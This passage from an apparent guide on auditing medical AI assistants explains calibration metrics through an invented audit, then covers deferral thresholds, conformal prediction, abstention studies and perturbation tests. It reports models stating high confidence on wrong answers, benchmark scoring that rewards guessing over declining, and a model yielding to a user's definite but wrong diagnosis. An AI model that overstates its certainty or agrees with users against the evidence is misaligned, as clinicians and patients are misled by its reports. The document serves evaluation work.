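Consistency across repeated answers can understate or overstate a model's accuracy. A model that alternates between two acceptable antibiotics looks unsure even though every answer is right. Ren and colleagues describe the opposite problem. If the only information given is a fever, a model may answer "flu" every time because flu is common in its training text, even though a fever alone can't distinguish flu from a cold or pneumonia.

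Repeated runs also take time. Han, Shin and colleagues (2026) ran each case 20 times in *Confidence Measurement Metrics in Multimodal Large Language Models for Ultrasound-Based Radiology Cases*. For GPT-5, the average processing time per case rose from 71 seconds for one run to 29 minutes for 20, and the number of tokens from about 6,000 to 128,000. About ten runs seemed to be enough. Running them in parallel would shorten the wait without reducing the cost.

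### Scoring the invented audit

The assistant gave only three levels of stated confidence in the invented audit. An answer counts as right if it passed.

| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 100 | 80 | 80% | 15 points |
| 80% | 60 | 45 | 75% | 5 points |
| 60% | 40 | 22 | 55% | 5 points |

Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the number of answers in each group:

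ECE = Σ (n_b ÷ N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

In this formula, n_b is the number of answers in group b and N is the total. For this audit, ECE is (0.5 × 0.15) + (0.3 × 0.05) + (0.2 × 0.05) = 0.10, so the assistant's confidence differs from its accuracy by 10 percentage points on average. The vertical bars remove the sign, so ECE doesn't show whether a model is overconfident or underconfident, but here the assistant is overconfident in every group.

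The Brier score works on single answers:

Brier score = (1 ÷ N) × Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

For each answer, pᵢ is the stated probability and yᵢ is 1 if the answer was right and 0 if it was wrong. A wrong answer at 95% adds 0.9025 to the sum, while a wrong answer at 60% adds 0.36. The sum over the 200 answers is 39.65, which gives a Brier score of 0.198. This is poor, because assigning every answer a probability of 73.5%, the overall pass rate, would give a slightly better score of 0.195.

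AUROC measures discrimination as the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong answer, with ties counting as half. The audit has 147 right and 53 wrong answers, which make 147 × 53 = 7,791 pairs. The right answer has the higher score in 3,450 pairs, and the scores are equal in 2,671. AUROC is therefore (3,450 + 1,335.5) ÷ 7,791, or 0.61, compared with an expected 0.5 for random confidence scores.

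### Reading a reliability diagram

A reliability diagram plots confidence on the horizontal axis against accuracy on the vertical axis, with one point for each group of answers. A perfectly calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal. Points below the diagonal show overconfidence, and points above it show underconfidence. The invented audit has points at (60, 55), (80, 75) and (95, 80). The first two are 5 percentage points below the diagonal, and the third, which represents half the answers, is 15 below.

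The diagram should show how many answers each point represents, because many models use only the top of the scale. *Would an LLM Match into a Residency?* (Fernandez-de-Retana, Zulaika and colleagues, 2026) tested four open models on 1,552 questions from Spain's residency exam and measured confidence from token probabilities. Average confidence was 91% to 99%, while accuracy was 62% to 76%, and most answers fell in the top confidence group. AUROC was about 0.80 for the three larger models and 0.76 for the smallest. The models were badly overconfident, but their few lower scores were informative, because answers with confidence below 90% were usually wrong.

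Two models can also have similar Brier scores and very different diagrams. In *Diagnostic Accuracy of Multimodal Large Language Models*, a study of blistering diseases of the mouth, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini Pro 3 had Brier scores of 0.104 and 0.109, but their ECEs were 0.251 and 0.083. The Brier score combines calibration with how well the scores separate right answers from wrong ones, so better separation or higher accuracy must have offset Claude's larger calibration error.

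### Recalibrating the scores

The hospital can correct the assistant's stated confidence by relabelling 95% as 80%, 80% as 75%, and 60% as 55%. On these data, this reduces ECE from 0.10 to zero and improves the Brier score from 0.198 to 0.186.

AUROC stays at 0.61 because relabelling leaves the answers in the same order. The 20 wrong answers still share the top label with 80 right ones, so they are no easier to find.

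Real models show the same pattern. Fernandez-de-Retana and colleagues compared Gemma-3-27B with MedGemma-27B, a version of the same model with extra medical training. MedGemma's average confidence was 4.7 points lower and its ECE was 0.026 lower, but it was 2.3 points less accurate and its AUROC was practically unchanged. The medical training lowered the model's confidence overall without making it better at identifying its wrong answers.

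Developers often recalibrate with temperature scaling, which uses one fitted number to soften all of a model's probabilities. In *Calibration and Conformal Prediction for Medical Question Answering in Arabic and English* (2026), this removed most of the calibration error from two overconfident open models. But withholding low-confidence answers still helped substantially only with the most accurate model. Auditors should therefore ask a vendor that advertises a low ECE for the AUROC too.

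### Fresh data, grouping and small samples

The ECE had to be zero because the auditors set the new labels using the same answers they then scored. A fair test needs answers that weren't used to set the labels. Fernandez-de-Retana and colleagues had eight years of exams, and used seven to estimate how accurate answers at each confidence level would be in the remaining one. A hospital can do something similar by setting the labels with one batch of graded cases and testing them on the next. It needs to do this again when the vendor changes the model.

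ECE also depends on how the analyst groups the answers. Most studies divide the confidence scale into ten equal bins, and errors inside a bin can cancel out. Suppose a model gives 50 answers at 82% confidence and gets 47 right, then gives 50 at 88% and gets 38 right. In a single bin from 80% to 90%, average confidence and accuracy are both 85%, so ECE is zero. If the two groups are scored separately, confidence is off by 12 points in each, and ECE is 0.12. The Brier score avoids this problem because it doesn't use bins. *Confidence Bench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses it as the main measure partly for this reason.

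Accuracy estimates from small groups are noisy. In the invented audit, the 95% confidence interval for accuracy in the top group is about 71% to 87%, which lies below the stated confidence, so the assistant is clearly overconfident there. The intervals for the other two groups, 63% to 84% and 40% to 69%, both contain the stated confidence. Those labels may therefore have been right, and changing 80% to 75% may only be fitting noise. The interval for AUROC is about 0.53 to 0.70.

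Chance also raises ECE, because a random gap in either direction counts as error. Even a perfectly calibrated assistant would have an average ECE of about 0.03 with groups of these sizes. If two tools have ECEs of 0.04 and 0.06 on 200 cases, the difference is probably due to chance.

### Which source is best at finding wrong answers

Bentegeac and colleagues gave nine models 2,522 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. Every model's typical stated confidence was between 90 and 100, whether the answer was right or wrong. AUROC ranged from 0.51 to 0.70 for stated confidence and from 0.71 to 0.87 for token probability. For GPT-4o, the best of the nine, 98% of answers above the most useful token-probability cut-off were right, compared with 66% of those below it.

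Token probability's advantage over stated confidence was mostly in ranking answers. GPT-4o's Brier score was 0.09 with token probability and 0.10 with stated confidence. The exam format also favoured token probability, because each answer was a single letter.

Sample consistency works well as a measure of confidence when answers are longer. *Mind the Gap* (Testoni and Calixto, 2026) tested ten open models on 1,810 clinical questions, with each model writing a long answer before picking an option. Semantic entropy over ten runs gave the best overall combination of calibration and discrimination, while most single-run methods did poorly on both. *On-premise medical AI agents for reliable clinical decision-making* reports a similar result for diagnoses in 551 cases, with an AUROC of 0.860 for consistency across runs and 0.747 for token probability.

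These results agree with an earlier comparison, cited by Testoni and Calixto, that used open-ended patient scenarios and models from GPT-3.5 to Llama 3. Consistency across 15 runs was generally the best way to tell correct answers from incorrect ones, with an AUROC of up to 0.79 for diagnosis. Nearly every method did worse on treatment questions than on diagnosis, which is a concern because physicians on OpenEvidence asked about treatment far more often.

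In their ultrasound study, Han and colleagues gave four newer models 94 quiz cases with images. They compared the first stated confidence with the share of 20 runs that gave the most common answer. They also tested a combined score, multiplying an option's share of the runs by its average stated confidence. For example, an option chosen in 12 of 20 runs with an average confidence of 80% scored 0.6 × 80, or 48. The table gives the AUROC for each method.

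| Model | First stated confidence | Share of 20 runs | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.53 | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| GPT-5 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.77 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| GPT-4o | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.63 |

Consistency was a far better measure than stated confidence for Gemini 3 Pro, but it made little difference for GPT-5 and did not help with Claude. With only 94 cases, most of the smaller differences could be due to chance. The combined score also had the lowest ECE for three of the four models. But Han and colleagues devised it after seeing the data, and it multiplies two fractions, which always lowers the score and so tends to reduce ECE in any overconfident model. A hospital should try more than one method on its own tool before paying for 20 runs of every question.

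### How far newer models differ

Even in 2024 and early 2025, language models were not always overconfident, though studies from that time left that impression. *Benchmarking the Confidence of Large Language Models in Answering Clinical Questions* (Omar, Agbareia and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 models on 1,965 multiple-choice questions. GPT-4o was right 74% of the time with an average confidence of 63%, so it was underconfident. In the study by Bentegeac and colleagues, the same model was at least 90% sure of most of its answers.

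How the researchers asked for confidence may explain much of this difference. Omar and colleagues told models to divide 100% among four options, which forces them to give something to the alternatives. Bentegeac and colleagues asked for one rating of the chosen answer. An auditor should choose the wording before the test and use the same wording in practice. The two studies agreed more closely on discrimination. None of the 12 models Omar and colleagues tested was much more confident when right than when wrong, and the largest difference was 5.4 points.

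By 2026, some models had become much better calibrated on exam questions. Boie and colleagues tested each of six models on 2,000 questions, 100 from each of 20 specialties. They calculated expected calibration error (ECE) within each specialty and averaged the results.

| Model | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 88.6% | 0.060 |
| GPT-5 | 91.1% | 0.063 |
| GPT-5-mini | 88.6% | 0.091 |
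| GPT-5-nano | 84.6% | 0.092 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 90.4% | 0.094 |
| GPT-4o | 85.7% | 0.127 |

Gemini 2.5 was the second most accurate model but only fifth in calibration. The difference between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 is too small to matter. Each specialty had only 100 questions, so part of every ECE in the table reflects chance gaps between confidence and accuracy.

Boie and colleagues are wrong to write that an ECE of 0.10 means confidently wrong recommendations in at least one in ten decisions. A model that is 90% sure of every answer and always right has an ECE of 0.10 but makes no errors. ECE can also be zero when one in twenty answers is confidently wrong, as when a model is 95% sure of every answer and right 95% of the time. The invented audit has an ECE of 0.10, and one in ten of its answers (20 of 200) is wrong at 95% confidence, but this match is a coincidence.

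An audit can measure how often a tool is confidently wrong by counting the wrong answers it gives with a stated confidence above some threshold. Tahermazandarani and colleagues did this with a threshold of about 80% on 500 questions from the exam collection that Boie and colleagues used. The rate was 3.4% for GPT-5, 18% for GPT-4o and 49.8% for Mistral-7B, a small open model. GPT-5 was slightly underconfident, with an average confidence of 81% and an accuracy of 83%. Mistral-7B was right half the time, with an average confidence of 99%.

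GPT-5 was well calibrated on the original questions, but much less so when the task changed. The team removed the right option from each question and added one that read "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer". GPT-5 chose the new option only 19% of the time, and its average confidence fell only to 69%. The test is a little unfair, because the case still contained enough information and only the right option was missing. Still, it shows that calibration measured on complete questions may not hold when something is missing, as it often is in a clinic.

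Newer models are not reliably better, either. ffrench-Constant and colleagues tested 15 models on 200 private questions, none specifically medical. Claude Opus 4.6 had a Brier score of 0.103 and was underconfident in all four question categories. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, one of the more recent models in the test, scored 0.367, much worse than the 0.1875 expected from guessing among four options and stating 25% confidence each time. GPT-5's score improved from 0.141 with little reasoning to about 0.12 with more.

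In another general test, *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), GPT-5.6-sol gave almost all its answers a confidence score between 90 and 100. In one part of the test, the answers in that range had an average confidence of 98.5% and an accuracy of 83%. Claude Fable 5 used a wider range of scores. Across models from six developers, 72% of the wrong answers with a numerical confidence score had a score of 80 or more.

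The weakness in discrimination is clearest with images. In *Benchmarking Off-the-Shelf Multimodal AI Models Against Dermatologists on Patient-Captured Skin Images* (2026), three models rated their confidence in their leading diagnosis from one to five. The ratings averaged 4.1 to 4.2 and barely varied from case to case. Their correlation with the dermatologists' confidence was 0.18 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 0.08 for Gemini 3 Flash, so the models were about as confident on cases the dermatologists found hard as on easy ones.

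An auditor in late 2026 can therefore no longer assume that a tool is overconfident, or by how much. None of these medical studies included a GPT-6 model, so a hospital buying a product built on one will have to do its own measurement of whether the product's stated confidence matches its accuracy.

### Calibration by specialty

An overall ECE can hide large differences between fields. Boie and colleagues found that the average ECE across the six models was 0.041 for skin questions and 0.141 for social and preventive medicine. The models were overconfident in preventive medicine, where they were least accurate. The researchers suggest that answers in this field may be more ambiguous and depend more on context, but they did not control for question difficulty. The questions also came from Indian medical entrance exams, and preventive medicine depends partly on national programmes, so specialties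 may rank differently elsewhere.

Testoni and Calixto also found that calibration and discrimination varied with the specialty and the type of question. The ten models did worst in speech and language pathology, where each answered only 27% to 35% of the four-option questions correctly. A clinician in that field could not tell this from a good overall score.

A local audit can rarely check every specialty. Two hundred cases spread over ten departments leave 20 for each, and an ECE based on 20 answers is mostly noise. It makes more sense to choose the one or two departments where staff rely on the tool most, or where a wrong answer would do most harm, and to grade at least a hundred cases in each. (Calibration can also differ between groups of patients, which calls for the comparisons described in a later section.)

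### Open-ended advice

Most of this evidence comes from multiple-choice questions, but doctors and patients mostly want a diagnosis or a plan in free text. *Just how sure are you?* (2026), a study of medical image questions, calls calibration of open-ended answers a fundamentally harder problem, because answers can be partly right or differ in how specific they are. A diagnosis of "pneumonia" may be correct but too vague to guide the choice of antibiotic. A plan can contain the right diagnosis, the wrong dose and no follow-up, and a single confidence score can't describe all three.

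The written pass rule in the invented audit partly solves this, because it turns every plan into a pass or a fail. A hospital can also ask for a separate confidence score for the diagnosis, the drug and dose, and the completeness of the plan, and grade each part on its own. This takes more work, but it shows whether confidence is high for the diagnosis and low for the dose, a difference that a single score can hide.

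Ren and colleagues tested open-ended diagnosis while varying how much of each case the model received, from a single exchange or sentence to the whole record. They compared 27 ways of measuring confidence, using Llama 3.1 and GPT-4.1. Diagnoses became steadily more accurate as the models were given more of the case, but no confidence measure worked well throughout. On two sets of doctor-patient conversations, asking the model for its confidence separated right from wrong diagnoses better than token probability or consistency did. On written exam cases, consistency did best.

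Simple stated confidence usually rose with accuracy as information was added, often with a correlation above 0.9. But each correlation is calculated from only six averages, one for each amount of information. It shows that the models were more confident with a full record than with one sentence. Picking out the wrong diagnoses among full records is a much harder test.

The team's own method, MedConf, looks up the symptoms expected for the proposed diagnosis and marks each one as present, missing or contradicted in the patient's account. The model then bases its confidence on that list. With Llama 3.1 on one of the conversation sets, MedConf's AUROC was on average 0.129 higher than that of the 27 other methods. The team ran this comparison itself, on a benchmark it also built. The idea is still attractive for clinical use, because a doctor can check a list of missing symptoms more easily than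 a percentage alone.

In *Patient-Facing Radiology Communication with LLMs*, models wrote explanations of radiology findings for patients and rated their own certainty. The correlation between certainty and accuracy never exceeded 0.124, and the models expressed high confidence in 88% of the answers that received the lowest accuracy score. The models, which included GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are old, but there is little comparable work on newer ones. Ferreira and Rosa found that only a minority of the healthcare studies in their review reported calibration.

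### Right answers for wrong reasons

Even a confidence score that ranks answers well does not measure the quality of the reasoning behind them. Fernandez-de-Retana and colleagues asked their four models to give a reason for accepting or rejecting each option on 108 exam questions. Another model then compared the reasons with physicians' commentaries. Depending on the model, 13% to 38% of the correct answers included an unsound reason for rejecting at least one wrong option.

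In one case, an ex-smoker with chronic lung disease had newly developed clubbed fingertips. MedGemma correctly chose lung cancer, but ruled out pulmonary fibrosis on the grounds that it does not usually cause clubbing. Pulmonary fibrosis is a classic cause of clubbing. The mistake did not affect the answer to that question, but a doctor who remembered the explanation could misjudge a later patient.

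Confidence did not help identify these errors, because it was about the same for correct answers whether the models' reasons were sound or unsound. For one model, it was slightly higher when the reasons were unsound. The exact rates of these errors are uncertain because no physician checked the grading model's work. The grading model sometimes misread a sound reason for rejecting a negatively worded option, which would have inflated the rates for all four models.

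Asking for reasons also changed the answers. Gemma-3-27B got 77% of the questions right when it gave only an option number, but 62% when it had to explain every option. An audit should collect answers and confidence scores in the format that doctors will see. If the tool shows its reasons, clinicians need to grade those too, even when the answer is correct.

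## Deciding when the model should defer to a clinician

Once a hospital knows how far it can trust a tool's confidence scores, it can use them to decide which answers need a full check. Deferral means the model declines to answer, or passes the case to a clinician, because its confidence is too low. Suppose the hospital in the invented audit wants its urgent care doctors to follow some of the assistant's plans after a quick read and send the rest to a senior colleague for review. The hospital needs a confidence cut-off, which depends on what a review costs and how much harm a wrong plan does.

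### Working out the threshold

Let r be the cost of a review, L the cost of following a wrong answer, and p the chance that the answer is right. A review costs r either way. Skipping it costs nothing if the answer is right and L if it is wrong, so the average cost of skipping is (1 − p) × L. If reviewers catch every error, a review is worth doing when r is less than (1 − p) × L, which is the same as:

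p < 1 − r/L

If following a wrong plan is 20 times as bad as having to do a review, then r = 1, L = 20 and the threshold is 95%. The hospital should review every plan with less than a 95% chance of being right.

The threshold depends on the decision. A poor choice of moisturiser might cost only twice as much as a review, which gives a threshold of 50%. A missed heart attack might cost a thousand times as much, which gives 99.9%. With a single threshold, the hospital would review too many trivial plans and too few dangerous ones. The formula also assumes that reviewers catch every error. If they caught only half, each review would do half as much good, and the threshold would fall to 1 − 1/(0.5 × 20), or 90%.

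The p in the formula is the assistant's true chance of being right, which may differ from the confidence it states. In the invented audit, the assistant stated 95% confidence in 100 plans. If the hospital relied on that figure, it would pass them all without review, including the 20 that are wrong. Their measured accuracy is 80%, well below the threshold, so the hospital should review all of them, as well as the other 100 plans, which were even less accurate.

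| Policy | Plans reviewed | Wrong plans followed | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review nothing | 0 | 53 | 1,060 |
| Review plans stated below 95% | 100 | 20 | 500 |
| Review everything | 200 | 0 | 200 |

For decisions this serious, the assistant saves no reviews. It would start to save some if the harm from a wrong plan were less than five times the burden of a review, because the threshold would then fall below 80%.

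A hospital also needs a fair number of graded answers before it exempts any group from review. If a group's true accuracy were exactly 95%, 59 right answers out of 59 would still happen about 5% of the time. So even a perfect record on 50 answers is not quite enough to show that the group meets the threshold.

### Errors against the share of cases answered

Hospitals that struggle to agree on values for r and L can still plot the error rate among the answers they would follow against the share of cases those answers cover. Researchers call this approach selective answering or selective prediction. The curve for the invented audit has three points.

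| Plans followed without review | Share of cases | Wrong plans | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Those stated at 95% | 50% | 20 | 20% |
| Those stated at 95% or 80% | 80% | 35 | 22% |
| All | 100% | 53 | 26.5% |

With a good confidence score, the error rate drops steeply as the tool answers fewer cases. Here, holding back half of the plans lowers the error rate only from 26.5% to 20%. A perfect score would rank all 53 wrong plans last, so the hospital could follow the other 73.5% without error. A random score would leave the error rate at about 26.5% however many plans the hospital held back. As with AUROC, changing the scores without changing their order doesn't affect the curve.

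Some confidence scores do much better than this on exam questions, as GPT-4o's token probabilities did in the study by Bentegeac and colleagues. The benefit also depends on the model. In the 2026 study of Arabic and English medical questions, it was substantial only for the most accurate model.

Some errors will get past any cut-off. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) points out that wrong answers aren't always random guesses, since models also repeat common human misconceptions and may do so with confidence. It also warns that automatic grading can mark a right answer wrong because the answer key words it differently. These grading mistakes make the curve look worse than it is, so clinicians should review the high-confidence "errors" before the hospital relies on the curve.

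### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction returns a set of possible answers large enough to include the right one at a rate the hospital chooses. It works better for questions with a limited list of answers, such as a diagnosis, than for whole treatment plans.

Suppose a hospital wants sets of possible diagnoses that contain the right one 90% of the time, and has 99 past cases with an agreed diagnosis. For each case, the software records the probability the model gave to the right diagnosis. It takes the tenth lowest of these probabilities as the cut-off, say 12%. A new patient arrives with abdominal pain, and the model gives appendicitis 70%, ovarian torsion 15%, a kidney stone 10% and everything else 5%. The set contains appendicitis and ovarian torsion, the two diagnoses above 12%. The hospital could accept the model's answer when the set has one diagnosis and send the case to a clinician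 when it has more than one.

The method works because the new case is equally likely to take any of the 100 places when ranked with the 99 old cases. It has a 10% chance of being among the lowest ten, in which case the set misses the right diagnosis. This holds even if the model is badly overconfident, because the cut-off comes from graded cases and doesn't depend on the probabilities being accurate. A poor model produces longer sets, and a set of eight diagnoses is of little use.

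All of this assumes that future cases resemble the 99. The assumption fails if the vendor replaces the model, if flu season changes the mix of illnesses, or if the hospital opens a clinic for sicker patients. The hospital can check by grading new cases and counting how many sets contain the right diagnosis. With 100 new cases, a count from about 84 to 96 is compatible with a true rate of 90%.

The 90% is also an average over all cases, and accuracy may be lower in the cases that skip review. Suppose that, out of 1,000 patients, 500 get a single diagnosis that nobody reviews and 500 get a longer list that a clinician checks. If 80 of the single diagnoses are wrong and 20 of the lists miss the right answer, the overall rate is still 90%, but 16% of the unreviewed diagnoses are wrong. A hospital that uses set size to decide which cases to review should therefore measure the error rate of the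 single diagnoses separately.

### Why models guess

A model could also decline to answer when it doesn't know, without relying on the hospital's cut-off, but many rarely do. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) puts much of the blame on how developers score their models. Three of its four authors worked at OpenAI when they wrote it.

Some errors begin in the first stage of training, when a model learns to predict text. One proof implies that, for facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays, the error rate after this stage should be at least roughly the share of facts that appear only once in the training text. If 20% of birthdays appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the text contains no mistakes. Developers use later stages of training to reduce such errors, and the way answers are scored matters in those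 stages.

Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Of ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know". Under this scoring, a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than declining to answer. Suppose two models each answer 70 of 100 exam questions correctly. One declines the other 30 and scores 70. The other guesses, gets 6 right and 24 wrong, and scores 76. Developers choose between versions of a model partly on such scores, so they tend to keep the versions that guess.

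Their remedy is to state in the question that a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points and that the model should answer only if its confidence is above t. The penalty is 1 point at a threshold of 50%, 3 points at 75% and 9 points at 90%. At 95% it is 19 points, which matches the hospital's rule. If one review counts as 1 point, following a right plan without review gains 1 point, while following a wrong one loses 20 but saves the review, for a net loss of 19. With this penalty, the cautious model in the example scores 70 and the guesser scores −380.

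Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) tested four models on 4,326 short factual questions, not specifically medical ones, in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, a later version of the work. They then added a simple check in which each model answered twice, compared its two answers, and declined to answer if they were inconsistent. The percentages below are calculated from the scores they report, so they may be off by a point.

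| Model | Right / wrong / declined | With the check |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% / 28% / 1% | 61% / 9% / 30% |
| GPT-5 | 49% / 44% / 7% | 42% / 14% / 44% |
| Grok 4 | 49% / 47% / 4% | 36% / 15% / 49% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% / 30% / 33% | 34% / 20% / 46% |

The check reduced GPT-5's wrong answers by about 30 points and its right answers by 7. A hospital would usually welcome that tradeoff, but all four models would have scored lower on a leaderboard that counts only accuracy.

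Stating the penalty in the question also helped. With a penalty of 1 point per error, it raised GPT-5's average score from 0.05 to 0.18. But at penalties of 3 and 9, both lower than the hospital's 19, all four models scored below zero without the consistency check, so a model that declined every question would have scored higher. It would be unwise to assume that the assistant will comply with a prompt that says "answer only if you are 95% sure".

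The arithmetic behind the argument about incentives is convincing, but the experiment does not measure how much of today's guessing comes from leaderboards. The paper also acknowledges that people rarely state a confidence threshold when they ask a question, and that sorting answers into right, wrong and "I don't know" leaves out hedged answers. A hospital that counts declined cases as failures when comparing tools will tend to buy the tool that guesses, so it is better to count those cases separately.

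### A radiology test that penalises errors

RadLE 2.0 ("Radiology's Last Exam") applies this kind of scoring to medicine. The CRASH Lab at Ashoka University in India gave 200 imaging cases to 16 models and a panel of radiologists. Each answer came with a confidence rating from 0 to 4, and "I don't know" was allowed. According to The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong*, the radiologists scored 988.7 out of 2,000 and the best model, Claude Fable 5, scored 758.

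Gemini 3 Pro had the highest accuracy of any model, almost matching the radiologists, but did not have the best main score. Its accuracy shows fast progress. *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues, 2025) reported 51% for the same model on the first version of the test, against 45% for trainees and 83% for qualified radiologists. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 did best on a separate index of how well a model hands uncertain cases to a radiologist. Open models and those trained for medicine tried to answer nearly every case and were often wrong.

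The scoring may reward models for overstating their confidence. A right answer given with high confidence earns full points, a wrong one loses the same number, and "I don't know" scores zero. With 2,000 points for 200 cases, full marks are 10 points per case. If a model has a 60% chance of being right, its expected score with high confidence is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10, or 2 points. If a middling rating gains or loses 5 points, the expected score with that rating is only 1 point. Under that assumption, high confidence gives the better expected score whenever the chance of being right is above 50%. The Decoder describes equal gains and losses only for high confidence, however, and a gentler penalty at the middle ratings could remove the incentive. The Brier score doesn't have this problem, because a model gets its best expected score by stating its true chance of being right.

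A break-even point of 50% is also far too low for most clinical decisions. One model could score 760 by getting 76 cases right with full confidence and answering "I don't know" to the other 124. Another could get the same score with 138 right and 62 wrong, all at full confidence. If each review costs the hospital 1 unit and each followed error costs 20, the first model would cost 124 units and the second 1,240. Anyone using RadLE 2.0 to choose a tool should look at the number of confident errors as well as the score.

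### How often models guess when they don't know

The AI testing firm Artificial Analysis uses a similar scale in its AA-Omniscience test, giving 1 point for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for declining to answer. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes 6,000 questions on 42 topics in six fields, including health. The firm also reports what it calls a hallucination rate, better understood as a guessing rate, which is the share of wrong answers among all the questions the model did not get right.

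Guessing was common when Artificial Analysis launched its test in November 2025. All but three models were more likely to give a wrong answer than a right one (*AA-Omniscience*, 2025). Guessing rates now vary widely. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a revised test with some easy questions removed, gives the lowest rate as 4%, for Gemini 4 Carbon at medium effort and Gemini 4 Argon at high effort. Claude Fable 5.2 led the revised test with 79% right and a net score of 67, so it got about 12% of the questions wrong, more than half of the 21% it did not get right. This spread suggests that developers can train models to decline to answer, whatever leaderboards reward.

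These are not medical error rates, because most of the questions have nothing to do with health. They also test what a model remembers, whereas a clinical tool can usually look things up. The rate ignores every question the model got right, so Claude Fable 5.2's guessing rate is high even though it was wrong on only about one question in eight. A model that declined every question would have a rate of zero, and LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, had one of the lowest rates, at 8%.

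### When the right answer is missing

In August 2026, Tahermazandarani and colleagues tested whether five models would decline to answer medical questions. They replaced the correct option with one for insufficient information and counted any other choice as wrong. Each model chose the insufficient-information option less than 40% of the time.

| Model | Declined | Wrong with confidence above 80% |
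|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 38% | 43% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 37% | 42% |
| Mistral-7B | 24% | 76% |
| GPT-5 | 19% | 19% |

A fifth model, Llama 3, declined 16% of the time. Its other figures are inconsistent, since the paper reports more confident wrong answers than wrong answers in total. Because the cases were complete, all the rates of declining probably look worse than they should.

The team also tried adding warnings to the original questions, such as a note that the information might be insufficient and the model should answer cautiously. They conclude that the warnings made no meaningful difference to confidence, which is fair for GPT-5, whose average confidence fell only from 81% to 80%. But GPT-4o-mini's rate of confident errors fell from 25% to 16% under the strongest warning, which a hospital might find worthwhile. The cases were unchanged, so ignoring the warning was not necessarily a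 mistake.

GPT-5's results show why a hospital shouldn't let the model decide when to defer. GPT-5 declined only half as often as GPT-4o, yet it was much less confident when it was wrong. Of its 404 wrong answers, 311 had a stated confidence of 80% or less, so software that sent every answer in that range to a clinician would have caught about three-quarters of its errors. The same rule would have caught less than a third of GPT-4o's. But GPT-5's average confidence on the original questions was only 81%, so the rule would probably also have sent many of its right answers to review.

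## Testing whether irrelevant details change the advice

An accurate tool may still give two patients with the same illness different advice because one of them writes in a more anxious tone. None of the measurements so far would reveal this, because they use each case in only one form. An auditor can test for it by making a controlled edit to a case, called a perturbation, and comparing the tool's advice on the two versions.

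If the auditor introduces a spelling mistake or moves the medication list to the end, the plan should stay the same. Edits to clinically relevant details should change the advice. For example, if the auditor changes a kidney function result from normal to severely reduced, the plan for a bladder infection should no longer include nitrofurantoin. If the auditor deletes the result, the tool's output should request it or express less confidence.

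An audit needs to test both whether the advice stays the same when an irrelevant detail, such as spelling, changes and whether it changes when a relevant one, such as a kidney result, does. A tool can pass either test for a bad reason. A chatbot that tells everyone to go to the emergency department will always pass the first, and a tool that picks its plan almost at random will often pass the second.

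### Writing the edits and checking them

Each edit should change one thing, so that the auditor knows what caused any difference.

| Edit | Original | Edited version | What to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling | "diarrhea since Tuesday" | "diarhea since tuesday" | No misspelled drug name resembles another drug |
| Layout | Medications in a sentence | The same medications as a list | Every dose is still next to its drug |
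| Word order | Symptoms, then past illnesses | Past illnesses, then symptoms | The order of events is still clear |
| Drug name | "takes Lasix" | "takes furosemide" | Both names mean the same drug and formulation |
| Tone | "My chest hurts on the stairs" | "I think my chest hurts on the stairs" | The symptom sounds no milder or more severe |

Edits that look harmless often damage the question. Augmentin contains clavulanate as well as amoxicillin, so replacing the brand name with "amoxicillin" changes the treatment. *Evaluating LLM Robustness Under Domain-Specific Prompt Perturbations in Public Health Applications* (2026) describes an exam question in which renaming the diagnostic tests made it harder to match the question to its answer options. A wrong answer after such an edit may only mean that the question was damaged.

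Tone is the hardest thing to change without also changing the medical content. In *Sense and Sensitivity*, Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o rewrite patients' messages to sound more colourful or more uncertain. Their instructions for the colourful version included "Emphasize symptoms slightly", and that emphasis could reasonably affect a doctor's decision. One of the uncertain versions changed "difficulty swallowing" to "some difficulty swallowing", which sounds milder.

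The same team also used a word list to exclude cases that mentioned pregnancy, the prostate and similar topics, then swapped or removed the patient's gender in the remaining cases. A word list can miss cases in which sex matters, such as a message about lower abdominal pain that never mentions pregnancy.

Clinicians therefore need to check every pair before the auditor runs it. Two clinicians can read both versions side by side, without seeing the tool's advice, and write down anything they would do differently for the second version. If either of them would change the plan, the auditor drops the pair or moves it to the test of relevant edits. Small changes in meaning are easy to spot side by side, but the clinicians can also see what the auditor is testing. Gourabathina and colleagues avoided that by never showing a physician two versions of one case, but their method makes it harder to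 tell whether different answers come from the edit or from the physicians.

Auditors can also vary how firmly the user states an opinion, such as by changing "could this be a migraine?" to "this is a migraine". In tests of models from early 2025, *Susceptibility of Large Language Models to User-Driven Factors in Medical Queries* (2025) found that GPT-4o performed well when information was missing but lost accuracy when the prompt presented an outside opinion as definite. A tool may therefore agree with a clinician who has already settled on the wrong diagnosis, even if it would have corrected the error when asked a more open question.

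### How often the advice changes when nothing else does

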